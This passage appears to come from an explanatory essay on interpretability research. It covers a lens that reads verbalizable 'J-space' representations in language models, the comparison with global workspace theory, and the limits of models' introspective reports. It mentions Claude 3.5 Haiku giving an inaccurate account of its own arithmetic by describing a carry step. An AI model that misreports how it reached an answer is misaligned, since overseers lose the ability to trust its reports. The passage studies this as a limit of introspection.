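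The lens also doesn't show how words relate to each other. The words "eyes", "nose", "three" and "two" aren't enough to state the recogniser's rule for Anna, which also depends on which number goes with which measurement and what to subtract. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. Those layers may contain nothing reportable, or the lens may be unable to read what is there.

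The 10% figure is a share of the variance in a model's activations, not the share of its knowledge that it can put into words. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, variance does not translate directly into an amount of information. For example, one activation might vary between −100 and 100 to track the position in a sentence, while another varies between −1 and 1 to mark the language as Spanish or French. The language activation has one ten-thousandth of the variance but may fully identify the language. The figure also describes activations at a given moment, while most of what the model has learned is in weights that it isn't using for a reportable purpose at that moment.

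Part of the link between the J-space and verbal reports follows from how the J-space is defined. The researchers chose directions that make the model write particular words, so it is not surprising that swapping them changes which word it writes, or that the rest of a concept's vector has little effect. J-lens directions also influence unusually many parts of the network, but Butlin, Shiller and colleagues note in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this too could be because the method selects influential directions.

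The definition does not explain all the results. The lens finds the direction for "French" through its effect on the word "French", but swapping it in also changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Swapping "spider" for "ant" also changed the number of legs the model gave. The directions evidently carry information that the model uses to work out other answers.

Evidence from models other than Anthropic's is more limited. *J-Space* applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a version of the spider prompt. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. This was one prompt with no swap, so it shows only that the lens can produce sensible words in another company's model. According to the introduction to the commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight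 model. Anthropic has released its code, so others can repeat the swaps on open-weight models.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. On this theory, many specialised systems work in parallel without our awareness, and we become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read. One of the systems produces speech, so we can report what is in the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache later helped develop a version based on neurons with long-range connections.

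Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They were particularly struck that the J-space had emerged through training without anyone designing it. They see similarities in its small capacity, its role in reasoning and the range of tasks that can use its contents. In one example, the same swap of France for China changed a model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, Gurnee and colleagues got the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the swap's strength.

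Dehaene and Naccache also point out differences from the human workspace. Loops between brain regions keep information active in the human workspace, whereas a transformer passes information up through its layers once for each piece of text. It can extend its thinking only by writing words and reading them back. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active words, while people can hold only three or four things in mind. Further tests suggested that many of those words were overlapping descriptions of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any moment across all the relevant layers.

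In the brain, a faint stimulus tends to enter the workspace either fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache wanted evidence of this in the model, and the researchers added an experiment that fed it blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they represented one country or the other.

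Butlin, Shiller and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some of a model's states are available for report and reasoning, but inconclusive evidence that these states form a single connected system. They add that the workspace in Baars's theory links separate specialist modules, and that the experiments did not find such modules in Claude. Only the claim about availability is needed to ask what a model can put into words, and that claim does not depend on whether the model is conscious.

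### Reporting a count and reporting how to count

When the model answers that a line has 46 characters, it gives the count without explaining how it counted or how it uses the count to place a line break. The researchers did not ask for an explanation, and an accurate count does not show whether the model could give one.

The same distinction applies to longer calculations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In successive layers, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49. If the model gave 21 and 42 as its intermediate results, the lens would support its account. But the lens did not show how the model added 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed this kind of step when it answered 36 + 59 correctly and then described carrying a 1.

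Dehaene and Naccache compare Haiku's mistake with choice blindness and cautiously suggest that the J-space may have the same limits as human introspection. This agrees with Ericsson and Simon's theory of verbal reports. On that view, a model could report the numbers that pass through its J-space but not the processes that produce them.

This limit can't be absolute, because the models that chose for Macbeth and Gregor Samsa could report, with some accuracy, preferences that were part of how they made choices. The J-lens might help explain how they did this. Researchers could use it on Atkinson and colleagues' two checkpoints to see whether words for the preferred features enter the J-space only in the checkpoint that reports them well.

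The model's 46 is like a bicycle rider saying that she is leaning five degrees to the right. She reports one of the quantities that Cook's controller uses, but not how to respond to it. Cook's own riders described both. If they had given him only the words "lean", "push" and "left", he would have had to work out the rest.
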